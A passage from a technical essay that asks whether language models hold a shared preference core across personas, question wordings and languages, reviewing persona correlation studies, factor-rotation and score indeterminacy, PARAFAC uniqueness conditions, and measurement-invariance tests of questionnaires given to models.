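- a contrarian who avoids whatever most people would choose
- a slacker who wants the least effort
- "Aura", an AI that believes it has subjective experience

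Most of the 21 correlations between the seven personas were weakly positive. The highest was 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, between the slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's correlation with the Assistant was −0.146.

Even if every pair had correlated at 0.51, the average profile would explain only 58% of the variance. The study reports no mean correlation, but "weakly positive" suggests one somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. If that guess is right, the average profile would explain 23% to 40% of the variance across these seven contexts, compared with 14% if they had nothing in common. For a large collection of similar personas, it would explain 10% to 30%.

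Noise could make the shared component look smaller than it is. Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and found that its utilities on 200 tasks correlated at 0.975 with those from no prompt at all. If the errors are independent, an observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities in the two conditions, apart from sampling error. The reliabilities here must therefore be about 0.975 or higher on average. The study reports no comparable check for the other personas, and their choices may be noisier. Still, reliabilities would have to be around 0.57 to reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to the observed 0.51. A shared preference for one position is also unlikely to explain the remaining agreement, because the team randomized the order of each pair.

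The way the team selected personas matters more, because it lowers $r$ by design. They wanted a varied set to test the model's internal representations, so they grouped the personas by their utilities, took one from each group, and treated any pair that correlated above 0.75 as redundant. For example, Aura's utilities correlated at 0.79 with those of a poet persona, and only Aura made the final set. The 16 conditions in the first round did not go through this filter.

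The prompts also include instructions about what to prefer. The slacker's prompt, for example, specifies questions that take one sentence to answer, so some of the disagreement between personas is just the model following instructions. Prompts that only name a character let the model's own tendencies have more influence. Mazeika and colleagues used such prompts for their simulated politicians ("You are Joe Biden."), yet some pairs agreed almost perfectly and others hardly at all. So even without explicit instructions about preferences, the core can look tiny or almost complete depending on which characters are chosen.

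Having thousands of tasks doesn't solve this problem, because the study still has only seven contexts. With 6,000 independent tasks, the standard error of a correlation near −0.15 is about 0.013, so chance in the selection of tasks doesn't explain the evil persona's negative correlation. But a margin of error for personas in general would have to come from resampling the personas, and it would be wide.

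### Fifty wordings of one question

A shared component should be easy to find across paraphrases of the same question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with choices that have no right answer. The options were 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common first names from the US census, and 199 names of fictional cities. For each of these three domains, the team formed 200 pairs, with each option in about two of them. They showed every pair in both orders under 50 wordings of the question, which makes 20,000 comparisons per model and domain. A language model wrote the wordings by repeatedly paraphrasing "Which of these two names do you prefer?"

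Some preferences recurred across all five models tested. The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, and they chose names popular among babies born in 2020 over less popular ones in 65% to 75% of comparisons. But the strength of such preferences, and sometimes their direction, varied with the wording of the question. When asked "Which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically earlier name or city, though that wording arguably asks a different question. The unusual results from other wordings, such as "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", are harder to explain.

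Blumer and colleagues then divided the variance in win rates into parts due to the wording, the pair of options, and noise:

| Model and domain | Wording | Pair | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, names | 6.7% | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, numbers | 19.5% | 9.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, numbers | 10.2% | 4.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, cities | 1.3% | 27.7% | 71.0% |

Across all the models and domains, wording accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variance and the pair for 3% to 42%. Noise makes up at least half of the variance in every case, because each win rate rests on very few answers, so these low shares are not strong evidence against a core. Comparing the first two columns with each other is more informative. For Haiku's choices between names, the pair explained about six times as much variance as the wording, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices between numbers,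 the wording explained about twice as much as the pair.

The noise column includes effects specific to one combination of wording and pair. If a new wording reverses the model's preference for one pair and leaves the others unchanged, the analysis counts the reversal as noise, because it is neither a general effect of the wording nor a general effect of the pair. Such reversals would lower the correlation between two sets of utilities, so the table can't be converted into a value of $r$.

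A separate analysis measured how well the choices fit a single ranking. When each comparison was decided by a vote across the 50 wordings, the best ranking found contradicted 7% of the results for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. Individual wordings varied much more. For numbers, the "put first" wording gave a ranking that contradicted only 0.2% of the results, while asking which number the model would "personally fancy" gave one that contradicted about a third. The "put first" wording was probably the least informative about preference, because a model can answer it consistently by sorting the numbers by size.

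These results differ from the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found when they rephrased their question, probably because the options were different. Their outcomes range from trivial gifts to disasters, and a change of wording won't make a model prefer the disaster. Wording can matter much more in a choice between 412 and 387. A core estimated from strong preferences therefore provides little evidence about weak ones.

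### The same model in several languages

Mazeika and colleagues' correlations across languages cover only two OpenAI models from 2024. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) provides figures for newer models, but it measures moral judgments, not utilities. Huang, Lu and Cai asked eight models about up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. In the main comparison, the model chose between two letters, each standing for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did". They balanced the order of the options and the wording of the question.

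The same model's judgments in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average. By the formula, an average over the six languages would explain about 90% of the variance. Within one language, judgments given as a letter and as a free sentence had a median correlation of 0.92, so switching language changed the judgments only slightly more than switching format did.

But the judgments of two different models in the same language also correlated at 0.81. Much of this agreement arises because every model condemns the clear violations and accepts the harmless acts. Huang and colleagues found that a model's judgments in two languages correlated at 0.79 among acceptable stories alone, 0.70 among contested stories and 0.43 among clear violations, where judgments varied little. The mix of items therefore affects $r$ as much as the mix of contexts does. Adding a few options that every persona hates would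 make the measured core larger without changing how the model ranks the other options.

Huang and colleagues also subtracted the average judgment of all the models in each language. The remainder of a model's profile correlated at 0.56 between languages. For a preference core, 0.88 is the relevant figure, because preferences that all models share count too. The 0.56 figure measures only how consistently a model differs from the other models across languages. This consistency varied widely, with correlations between pairs of languages ranging from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol but from 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen3.8-27B.

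Simple agreement rates can overstate how stable a model's preferences are across languages. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of them, and Mistral Large on 50%. But in German, Mistral voted no on 83% of the proposals. A model that voted no at random 83% of the time in every language would give the same answer in all four on 48% of proposals. Mistral's 50% is therefore little evidence of any stable view about the proposals. A correlation across items avoids this problem because it ignores a general tendency to vote no.

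### Why a comparison of models can't answer the question

Some studies report much larger percentages for stability, but most of them calculate the percentage from a different total variance. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the identity of the model explained over 90% of the variance in political test results and the phrasing under 2%. This shows that phrasing rarely changes which of two models is further to the left, not that 90% of any one model's preferences are stable. If the figures were exactly 90% and 2%, removing the differences between models would leave 10 points of variance, and phrasing would account for 2 of them, or a fifth. A more varied set of models would reduce phrasing's share of the total without making any model less sensitive to phrasing.

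The same effect appears when the comparison is between personas instead of models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-report scores, and the design of the prompt explained 0.5%. *Stable Personas* interprets this as stability, which is correct within each persona. But the result counts against a core that spans personas, because the scores depend almost entirely on which persona the model has.

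A table of many models under one prompt, like that of Plisiecki and colleagues, is even less helpful. If all their models reversed every answer under an evil persona, the leading component would still explain the same share of the variance.

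## Can the core be told apart from other equally good solutions?

A component can explain most of the variance even when many others would explain it equally well. Steiger's *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* describes a hierarchy of such problems. The correlations may not determine the noise variances. Even when the noise variances are known, they don't determine the loadings, and even known loadings don't determine the factor scores. An additive core avoids all three problems, but only because the analyst chose a convention for averaging the contexts.

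### Rotation can create the appearance of a core

With uncorrelated factors, the factor model requires the correlations to have the form $\Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi$. Multiply the loadings $\Lambda$ by any rotation matrix $Q$, which means any matrix with $QQ^\top = I$, and the first term stays the same:

$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^\top = \Lambda QQ^\top\Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$$

The rotated loadings $\Lambda Q$ fit exactly as well as the original loadings. The analyst can only flip the sign of a single factor, but can rotate the axes by any angle when there are two.

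The table shows four invented items, two requests for something harmful and two for creative writing. Each item loads 0.8 on its pair's factor. The last two columns show the loadings after rotating the factors by 45 degrees, which multiplies each 0.8 by 0.71.

| Item | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening letter | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
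| Advice on bribery | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Short story | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Poem | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the original solution, the letter and the bribery request correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After rotation they correlate at 0.57² + 0.57², which is also 0.64 apart from rounding. The letter and the poem correlate at 0 before rotation and at 0.57² − 0.57² = 0 after it. So two unrelated preferences fit the data as well as a "general" preference for all four items plus a contrast between harm and creativity.

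Suppose the four variables are instead contexts, with two wordings of the Assistant's prompt replacing the harmful items and two wordings of a poet's prompt replacing the creative ones. The Assistant's utilities and the poet's are completely uncorrelated, yet the rotated solution has a factor with the same loading, 0.57, in every context, as a core would.

Two contexts can both load positively on a factor even when they disagree. If we ignore noise, loadings of 0.65 for both on one factor, and of 0.76 and −0.76 on another, reproduce the negative correlation between Gemma's Assistant and evil utilities. So positive loadings on a factor are not enough to show that a core exists. Rotating the factors doesn't change the correlations, so an analyst should use those to judge whether two contexts agree overall. Identifying which preferences the contexts agree on requires factors, and the answer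 depends on how the factors are rotated.

The loadings of 0.8 in this example are an assumption, because the correlation of 0.64 fixes only the product of two loadings, which could equally be 0.9 and 0.71. Steiger points out that four variables never determine the noise variances of a two-factor model. With $p$ variables and $m$ factors, the noise variances are almost certainly determined if $(p-m)^2 > p+m$. Seven personas meet this condition with three factors (16 against 10) but not with four (9 against 11).

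Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, argues that finding a unique solution matters when factors are meant as causes. L. L. Thurstone, who also devised the model behind the utilities, called the search for one "an illusory hunt for absolutes", and Harshman accepts this only for factors that merely summarise data, such as the dimensions of a set of boxes. In his example, one general ability plus several specific skills can fit the same intelligence test scores as a set of correlated abilities, but the two accounts predict different patterns of damage from drugs or brain injury. Similarly, if one general preference drives all four items, retraining that weakens it should change the model's interest in poems as well as in bribery, whereas if there are two separate preferences, retraining could change only one.

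### Known loadings still leave the scores open

When contexts are the variables, a task's score on a core factor would be its "core utility". Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, notes that infinitely many sets of scores fit any common factor model, even once the loadings are settled, and that few textbooks mention this.

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works through a case with four tests that load 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on one factor $f$ with a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of $f$ from the tests, written $\hat f$, has a variance of only 0.74. The other 0.26 has to come from something uncorrelated with all four tests:

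$$f = \hat f + u$$

Any variable $u$ with that variance and no correlation with the tests works. If $u$ works, so does $-u$, which gives a second factor $f^* = \hat f - u$ that fits exactly as well. Since $\hat f$ and $u$ are uncorrelated, the correlation between $f$ and $f^*$ is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, so each factor predicts only 23% of the other's variance.

Louis Guttman published the general result in 1955. If $\rho_f$ is the multiple correlation of the factor with the observed variables (the correlation between $f$ and $\hat f$), two equally valid sets of scores can correlate as low as

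$$\rho_f^2 - (1-\rho_f^2) = 2\rho_f^2 - 1$$

The lowest possible correlation between two sets of scores that fit equally well reaches zero at $\rho_f = 0.71$. When $\rho_f$ is lower, two such sets can rank the tasks in partly opposite orders.

Ward, in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, applies this to a design in which observers rate each person in several situations. Put tasks in the place of persons and contexts in the place of situations, and the design becomes the one for a preference core. If all $k$ contexts load equally on a single factor and correlate at $r$, then

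$$\rho_f^2 = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For the seven personas tested on Gemma, a plausible guess for the mean correlation between personas was 0.1 to 0.3. The worst-case correlation between two valid sets of core utilities is then −0.13 if the mean is 0.1, 0.27 if it is 0.2 and 0.50 if it is 0.3. With a mean of $r = 0.2$, it would take 76 personas to guarantee that any two sets correlate at 0.9 or more. These figures are optimistic because they assume that one factor with equal loadings fits, which the evil persona makes doubtful.

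Adding tasks won't reduce the indeterminacy. Tasks play the role of respondents here, and Johnson explains that extra respondents reduce sampling error, but the indeterminacy remains even with data on the whole population. The scores are therefore as indeterminate with 6,000 tasks as with 500. Adding contexts does help, provided that they depend on the same factor. Johnson imagines adding a navigation problem to four tests of mental rotation. The new factor might still be mental rotation, or it might be a broader spatial ability, and it may never be possible to tell which from the data. Steiger is more pessimistic and thinks new tests will almost certainly not fit the old factors. With personas, the analyst is trying to find out whether a new one depends on the same factor, so can't assume that it does.

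This indeterminacy matters little for predicting choices. The arbitrary part $u$ is uncorrelated with every observed context, so adding it to $\hat f$ does not improve the prediction of any of them, and $\hat f$ correlates at 0.86 with every valid version of Johnson's factor. Some theorists also hold that the true scores are unique but unknown, which would make the indeterminacy a kind of ordinary uncertainty. But it is a serious problem for claims about single tasks, such as the claim that a model's underlying utility for writing poems is 1.3, whatever persona it has adopted.

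Principal components and averages have determinate scores because they are calculated directly from the data. But Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the observed variables can serve as a common factor, which must leave the residuals unrelated to the factor and to one another. An analyst who wants determinate scores therefore has to give up a common cause that fully accounts for the correlations.

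### The additive split needs a convention

In the additive model, $x_{ci} = m_i + d_{ci}$, the core utility $m_i$ and the context effect $d_{ci}$ are both unknown. Adding 5 to $m_i$ and subtracting 5 from $d_{ci}$ in every context changes nothing observable. The number can be different for each task, so without a further constraint the core could be any profile.

The usual constraint is that each task's context effects sum to zero, which makes the core the plain average. Other constraints fit the data just as well. A weighted sum of the effects can be zero, which makes the core a weighted average, or the effects can be zero in one reference context. Here is what four constraints do to the earlier example with the Assistant, the mathematician and the evil persona:

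| Constraint | Proof | Story | Summary | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.67 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Evil persona has half the weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| Evil persona has a tenth of the weight | 1.7 | 0.9 | −0.65 | −1.95 |
| Assistant is the reference | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

In the middle two rows, the Assistant and the mathematician share the remaining weight equally. The core utility of the harmful request ranges from −3 to 0.25, even though the choices stay the same. A task therefore has no definite core utility until we specify which contexts count and how much.

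Some conclusions hold under any choice of non-negative weights. The proof and the story rank above the summary in all four rows, for example, because all three contexts rank them that way. These unanimous rankings are the part of an additive core that the data identify. An analyst could report just these rankings and the tasks on which the contexts disagree.

The average across personas can also be weighted unintentionally. Utilities fitted separately for each persona have arbitrary units, and doubling one persona's utilities doubles its influence on the average. Standardising each persona's utilities prevents this, but giving every persona equal influence is also a choice of weights.

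Ward's design sets the weights in the standard way, by defining a person's "universe score" as the average over all possible conditions and assuming that the researcher sampled conditions at random from that universe. This is a reasonable idealisation for observers or occasions, but personas have no obvious universe, and researchers select them for variety or because they seem interesting.

### Fixing the axes by assumption

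The traditional way to choose a rotation is to look for *simple structure*, Thurstone's idea that each variable should depend strongly on only a few factors. In the four-item example, this criterion selects the original solution, which contains zeros. Varimax rotation automates the search.

Rotations such as varimax can split up a real core because they aim for simple structure, which favours solutions in which no factor affects every variable. The most careful users of simple structure chose their variables so that no factor would affect them all, but a core, by definition, affects every context.

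Harshman also argues that replication doesn't show that a rotation is correct. Cattell had taken finding the same factors in different groups, with different tests, as proof that they were real. But if the true structure is not simple, rotating to simple structure will distort it in the same way each time, and the distorted factors will replicate. Rotating to the most complicated structure would probably give consistent results too. High congruence between two halves of a dataset is therefore evidence that some stable structure exists, but not that the rotated factors are its true causes.

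In *PARAFAC*, Harshman and Lundy (1994) criticize automated versions of Thurstone's idea, such as varimax, but not the original. The automated versions can place a factor through any cluster of similar variables the researcher included. An analyst who includes five wordings of a mathematician's prompt may therefore well find a mathematician factor.

*Anchor items* fix the axes more openly. With two uncorrelated factors, setting one loading to zero is enough. If the analyst declares that the poem doesn't load on the harm factor, the 45-degree solution is no longer allowed. Some rotation will always satisfy that one zero, so the analyst can't test it against the data, but can test any further zeros. A context can also be an anchor. The analyst could declare that the Assistant's utilities depend only on the core, apart from noise, and measure every other persona against them. This is convenient,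 but it makes the Assistant the core by definition.

An analyst with a theory can instead rotate the factors to match a fixed target as closely as possible, such as human ratings of how harmful each task is. This determines how strongly each persona's utilities depend on those ratings, and in which direction. But the rotation finds the closest match even when the theory is wrong, so the analyst has to check how close the match is. Harshman observes that the more a researcher must know in advance to justify a rotation, "the less one stands to learn from a factor analysis".

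### Letting changes between contexts fix the axes

In 1944 Cattell proposed a method he called *parallel proportional profiles* for choosing among equally good solutions. If a factor is a real influence and a change of circumstances makes it stronger, all its loadings should grow in the same proportion. Arbitrary rotations of the real factors won't behave this way, so the analyst should look for the axes along which the loadings before and after the change are proportional.

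The four items show why this works. Suppose researchers give them to many models under two prompts, and the second prompt doubles the influence of the harm factor and halves that of the creative factor. The covariance of the two harmful items rises from 0.64 to 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, while the covariance of the two creative items falls from 0.64 to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. On the 45-degree axes, both pairs have the same squared loadings, so stretching one axis by $g$ and the other by $h$ gives both pairs the same covariance, $0.32g^2 + 0.32h^2$. The rotated solution therefore fails, because no values of $g$ and $h$ can give 2.56 for one pair and 0.16 for the other.

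If the second prompt had doubled both factors, the rotated axes would have worked just as well, so the two factors have to change by different proportions. The argument also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated under both prompts. Harshman and Lundy show that a constant correlation is enough, but that the solution is no longer unique if the correlation can change freely.

In the first serious test of Cattell's method on living subjects, one sample of rats varied more in hunger and another in thirst. The method did not clearly recover the two drives, whereas simple structure did. Part of the problem was that the method needs all of a factor's loadings to change in the same proportion between samples, but Cattell worked with correlations, which rescale each variable. If a factor's variance doubles, a loading of 0.5 rises by 26%, to 0.63, while a loading of 0.9 rises by only 5%, to 0.95.

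Harshman built the idea into the factor model itself and fitted it to the raw scores. The result is PARAFAC, short for parallel factor analysis. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang arrived at the same model independently in 1970. For model $m$, context $c$, item $i$ and factors $r = 1, \dots, F$,

$$x_{mci} = \sum_{r=1}^{F} a_{mr}\,b_{cr}\,\ell_{ir} + e_{mci}$$

Each factor has one weight per model, one weight per context and one loading per item. Harshman tested the method on recordings of 11 people saying 8 vowels, each described by four frequencies. The method gave a unique solution with three factors, which matched what phoneticians already knew about vowels.

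Joseph Kruskal proved the best-known condition for uniqueness in 1977. It uses the *k-rank* of a table of weights, the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. As ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, state it, the solution is guaranteed to be unique if

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2F + 2$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ hold the weights of the models, contexts and items. The remaining freedom is trivial: the analyst can reorder the factors, or rescale a factor in one table and undo it in another. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. However, as *Kruskal’s theorem* (2009) notes, every k-rank must be at least 2, so no two factors may have proportional weights in any of the three tables.

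For two factors, the condition requires 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Suppose an aversion to harm has weights of 1 for the Assistant and −0.8 for the evil persona, while a dislike of summaries has a weight of 1 for both. The columns (1, −0.8) and (1, 1) are not proportional, so the contexts contribute one of the required 2s. Two paraphrases that leave both preferences unchanged give the column (1, 1) for both, and the condition fails. Opposed personas make a core look smaller as a share of the variance, but they are much better than paraphrases for identifying what it consists of.

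PARAFAC would also separate a core from a shared axis. Flipping a factor's sign in all contexts at once is harmless, but the data determine whether two contexts have the same sign. The dislike of summaries keeps its sign across contexts, so it belongs to a core, while the aversion to harm changes sign and does not. To make this distinction, the analyst must fit the utilities directly. Fitting covariances between items, as in the four-item example, has looser requirements, but the context weights then enter only as squares, so a reversed preference looks the same as a preserved one.

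Harshman and Lundy explain that the data can have a different zero point for each combination of model and context, but must share one unit. This is a practical obstacle because Thurstonian utilities from separate fits differ in both zero point and unit. Standardising within each combination is sensible for comparing two rankings, but it would therefore distort the proportions here. The researcher would need to establish a common unit, for example by assuming that comparisons are equally noisy in every combination.

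A unique solution can also be an accident of one sample. Harshman and Lundy recommend running the fitting procedure from six random starting positions to check that it reaches the same solution each time, and then repeating the analysis on random halves of the data. They also stress that uniqueness means little when it comes from an arbitrary rule. Principal components, for example, are unique only because of how the method defines them.

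### Do personas rescale preferences or replace them?

PARAFAC would identify a preference core only if contexts behave as it assumes. Harshman distinguishes two cases. In *system variation*, one influence acts on everything at once, as when inflation rises across an economy and affects each business according to its sensitivity. In *object variation*, each individual changes separately. One person's hostility may rise this month while another's falls, so repeated personality questionnaires don't fit PARAFAC. But Harshman adds that researchers can impose system variation by changing the instructions for everyone.

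Every model receives the same persona prompt, which is encouraging, but PARAFAC also requires the prompt to change a given factor by the same proportion in every model. That assumption fails if one model plays the cruel character fully and another keeps refusing harmful tasks. Models may also differ in how they respond to a change of language. Huang and colleagues found that some models kept their distinctive moral judgments across languages much better than others did, though noise may explain some of the gap.

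Studying one model avoids this problem but leaves only a two-way table of contexts and items, so the researcher needs a third dimension. Paraphrases are a weak choice because they barely change strong preferences and so give the factors nearly proportional weights. Varying how forcefully the prompt imposes each persona seems more promising. As the instruction gets stronger, the Assistant's preferences should fade and the persona's should grow.

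A persona could still change the loadings themselves. The correlation of −0.146 between Gemma's Assistant and evil utilities has two possible explanations. The evil persona may reverse a harm factor that accounts for 57% of the variance and keep every other preference. The correlation would then be 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14, and the two personas would share a substantial core. (This is the solution with loadings of 0.65 and 0.76, interpreted causally.) Alternatively, the evil persona may have a new set of preferences that happens to correlate slightly negatively with the Assistant's, in which case there is no core.

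PARAFAC could support the first story if the same factors reappeared across many personas with different weights. It works less well for preferences found in only one persona. If a liking for proofs and a dislike of fiction both appear only in the mathematician persona, their context weights are proportional, so PARAFAC can't use differences between contexts to separate them. Harshman and Lundy say the method can still recover the space that such factors span, but not their individual directions.

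A researcher can test this assumption by analysing each persona separately, using several models or several strengths of the prompt, and checking whether the item loadings match apart from a change of scale. This is close to testing a questionnaire for metric invariance, meaning equal loadings in different groups. Approximate agreement is enough for PARAFAC. If the loadings differ widely, the fit will be unstable, and the researcher can't claim to have found common factors. The correlations between contexts, and the rankings on which every context agrees, would still be valid.

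## Do questionnaires measure the same thing across languages and personas?

Suppose a model scores 3.0 for anxiety on an English questionnaire and 2.6 on the French version. The model may answer less anxiously in French, or the French statements may be harder to agree with. Personas raise the same problem. A low score from a stoic character could mean that the character reports little worry, or that its answers no longer depend on worry. Psychologists who compare countries or age groups deal with this problem by testing for *measurement invariance*.

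William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. Let $X$ be a respondent's answers, $\xi$ their position on the trait and $g$ their group. A questionnaire is invariant if, for every position $y$ and every group,

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the answers. Once we know a respondent's position on the trait, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer.

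In *Position* (2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, who argue against giving AI systems human tests, explain the definition with a linear model of each item:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ and the residual $\varepsilon_i$ work as in the earlier factor models. The *intercept* $\alpha_i$ is the average rating from respondents at zero on the trait. Suppose "I worry about things" has a loading of 0.8 in both languages, but its intercept is 3.0 in English and 2.6 in French because the translator chose a stronger verb. A respondent at zero then scores 0.4 lower in French without being any less anxious.

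Measurement invariance means that equal positions on a trait lead to equal answers. It doesn't establish a preference core, because the positions themselves can differ. The Assistant and a cruel persona could be at opposite ends of a trait and still satisfy Meredith's definition. Invariance only makes their scores comparable, and those scores might show that they disagree about everything.

### Four tests in sequence

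The usual test is *multigroup confirmatory factor analysis*. The analyst fits one factor model to all the groups at once and adds constraints in four steps.

| Step | What must be equal across groups | What the analyst may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | The broad structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | The variances of the traits and the relations between them |
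| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average positions on the traits |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | Observed scores on the questionnaire |

If the residuals are normally distributed and independent of each other, a questionnaire that passes all four steps fully satisfies Meredith's definition. According to *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a failure at the metric step suggests that some items mean different things in different groups or attract different response biases.

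Extra constraints can't improve the raw fit, so the analyst has to decide how much deterioration is too much. The most common yardstick is the *comparative fit index* (CFI):

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_B - df_B}$$

Here $M$ is the model under test, $B$ is a baseline model in which no items correlate, and $df$ is the degrees of freedom. A CFI of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the model fits no better than the baseline. Values above 0.95 usually count as good and values above 0.90 as acceptable. Under a widely used rule from Fang Fang Chen, a step fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.010, or if a second index, the RMSEA (roughly, misfit per degree of freedom), rises by more than 0.015.

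### Simulated men and women

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) ran this sequence on personas. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for human volunteers when psychologists develop a new questionnaire. They told GPT-4o mini to fill in a whole questionnaire as a man or woman of a given age from the United Kingdom, and averaged the answers to each item over three wordings of the prompt.

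One questionnaire has 25 items about how competent people feel with digital technology. The team simulated 153 men and 178 women and compared the two groups. The table shows the CFI at each step and the results for three other questionnaires whose prompts also specified ethnicity.

| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital competence | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
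| Perception of climate change | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 | 0.554 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

For digital competence, the simulated men and women share a factor structure, and forcing their loadings to be equal barely worsens the fit. Also forcing their intercepts to be equal lowers the CFI by 0.021, twice what Chen's rule allows. The misfit rises from 4.7% to 6.8% of the baseline model's, an increase of more than 40%. So a simulated man and a simulated woman who are equally confident still rate some items differently, and comparing the two groups' averages is not safe. The CFI drops only slightly at the last step, but this doesn't make the comparison safe, because the strict model keeps the intercept constraints that already failed. Cipriani and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis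 of invariance across gender as supported.

The climate questionnaire fits poorly even at the first step. The two questionnaires about AI pass every step, but the team had built them by factor-analysing simulated answers from the same model, so it had already selected items that fit together well in this kind of data.

These results are evidence about how GPT-4o mini plays characters. Within each gender, the prompts for the digital competence questionnaire differed only in age, so the loadings show which ratings vary together with the character's age or with random sampling. The pattern is much the same for men and women. The model could have learned this pattern from text about how people of different ages use computers.

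A comparison with real people supports this reading. Each simulated person had a real counterpart of the same age and gender. The simulated score for communicating online correlated more strongly with the real score for solving problems (0.35) than with the real score for communicating (0.30). The simulation seems to capture a general link between demographics and confidence better than it captures the separate skills.

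None of this is evidence about the model's own preferences, because GPT-4o mini was describing other people's confidence and the test didn't include the Assistant. A model with no stable preferences of its own could still produce perfect invariance between the simulated men and women, as long as it was consistent about which answers go together.

### Why models make poor samples

Cipriani and colleagues could at least generate hundreds of respondents, but a study that treats each model as one respondent usually has between five and twenty. Common guidelines recommend about 300 respondents, or ten per item. Nine models that answer ten items give a correlation matrix of rank eight at most, so standard maximum-likelihood estimation can't fit even a one-factor model in a single language.

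Running each model several times adds more questionnaires but little independent information. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this redundancy with the *design effect*, $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of runs per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same model. With nine models, five runs each and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 4.6, so the 45 completed questionnaires provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. Counting each model only once doesn't fully solve the problem. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues note in *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in models, that significance tests on 11 to 20 models give false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

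Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a persona gave the same answer to most items on every run, even at a temperature of 1. An item with constant answers doesn't correlate with anything, so it has no factor loading to compare. Factor analysis of repeated runs can therefore reveal less about a model's answers when they are more stable.

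Personas restore the variance, but they also change the respondent. Sühr and colleagues point out in *Position* that researchers have not agreed on whether a model is one individual or a population. If it is an individual, variation across its repeated runs is measurement noise, but if it is a population, the analyst must say which personas belong to it and how to sample them. Cipriani and colleagues concede that treating random variation in one model's output as differences between people is a "category error".

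The standard multigroup test also assumes separate samples, but cross-language studies test the same models in both languages. A better design treats the two languages as repeated measurements of each respondent and lets the residual of each item correlate with the residual of its translation. An analyst could do this for one model by giving it 300 persona descriptions in both languages. This would show whether the questionnaire separates the personas in the same way in both languages, but not whether the Assistant's own preferences stay the same across them.

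### Human factors in model answers

The first step of the sequence can also be used to compare models with humans. Sühr and colleagues gave the 60 items of a standard personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each with 100 personas. In human samples, the items form five groups that correspond to the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. The items did not group this cleanly for any of the models.

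Sühr and colleagues fitted a five-factor model to all the items and found a comparative fit index (CFI) of at most 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. The human benchmark, from a related questionnaire, didn't fit well either, with a CFI of 0.71. When they fitted each trait separately with a single factor, GPT-4 (0.78) came very close to humans (0.79). Dividing each trait into three narrower facets raised the human figure to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. Because no model's answers fitted acceptably on their own, they didn't go on to constrain the loadings to be equal.

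*Position* adds an example from GPT-4 without personas. Answers to a questionnaire item about being "inventive" and finding clever ways to do things should depend mainly on open-mindedness. The item's loading on that trait is 0.60 in humans but 0.25 in GPT-4, so the trait explains 36% of the variance in human answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The GPT-4 figure comes from 100 repetitions of one questionnaire, after the team dropped 18 items whose answers never varied.

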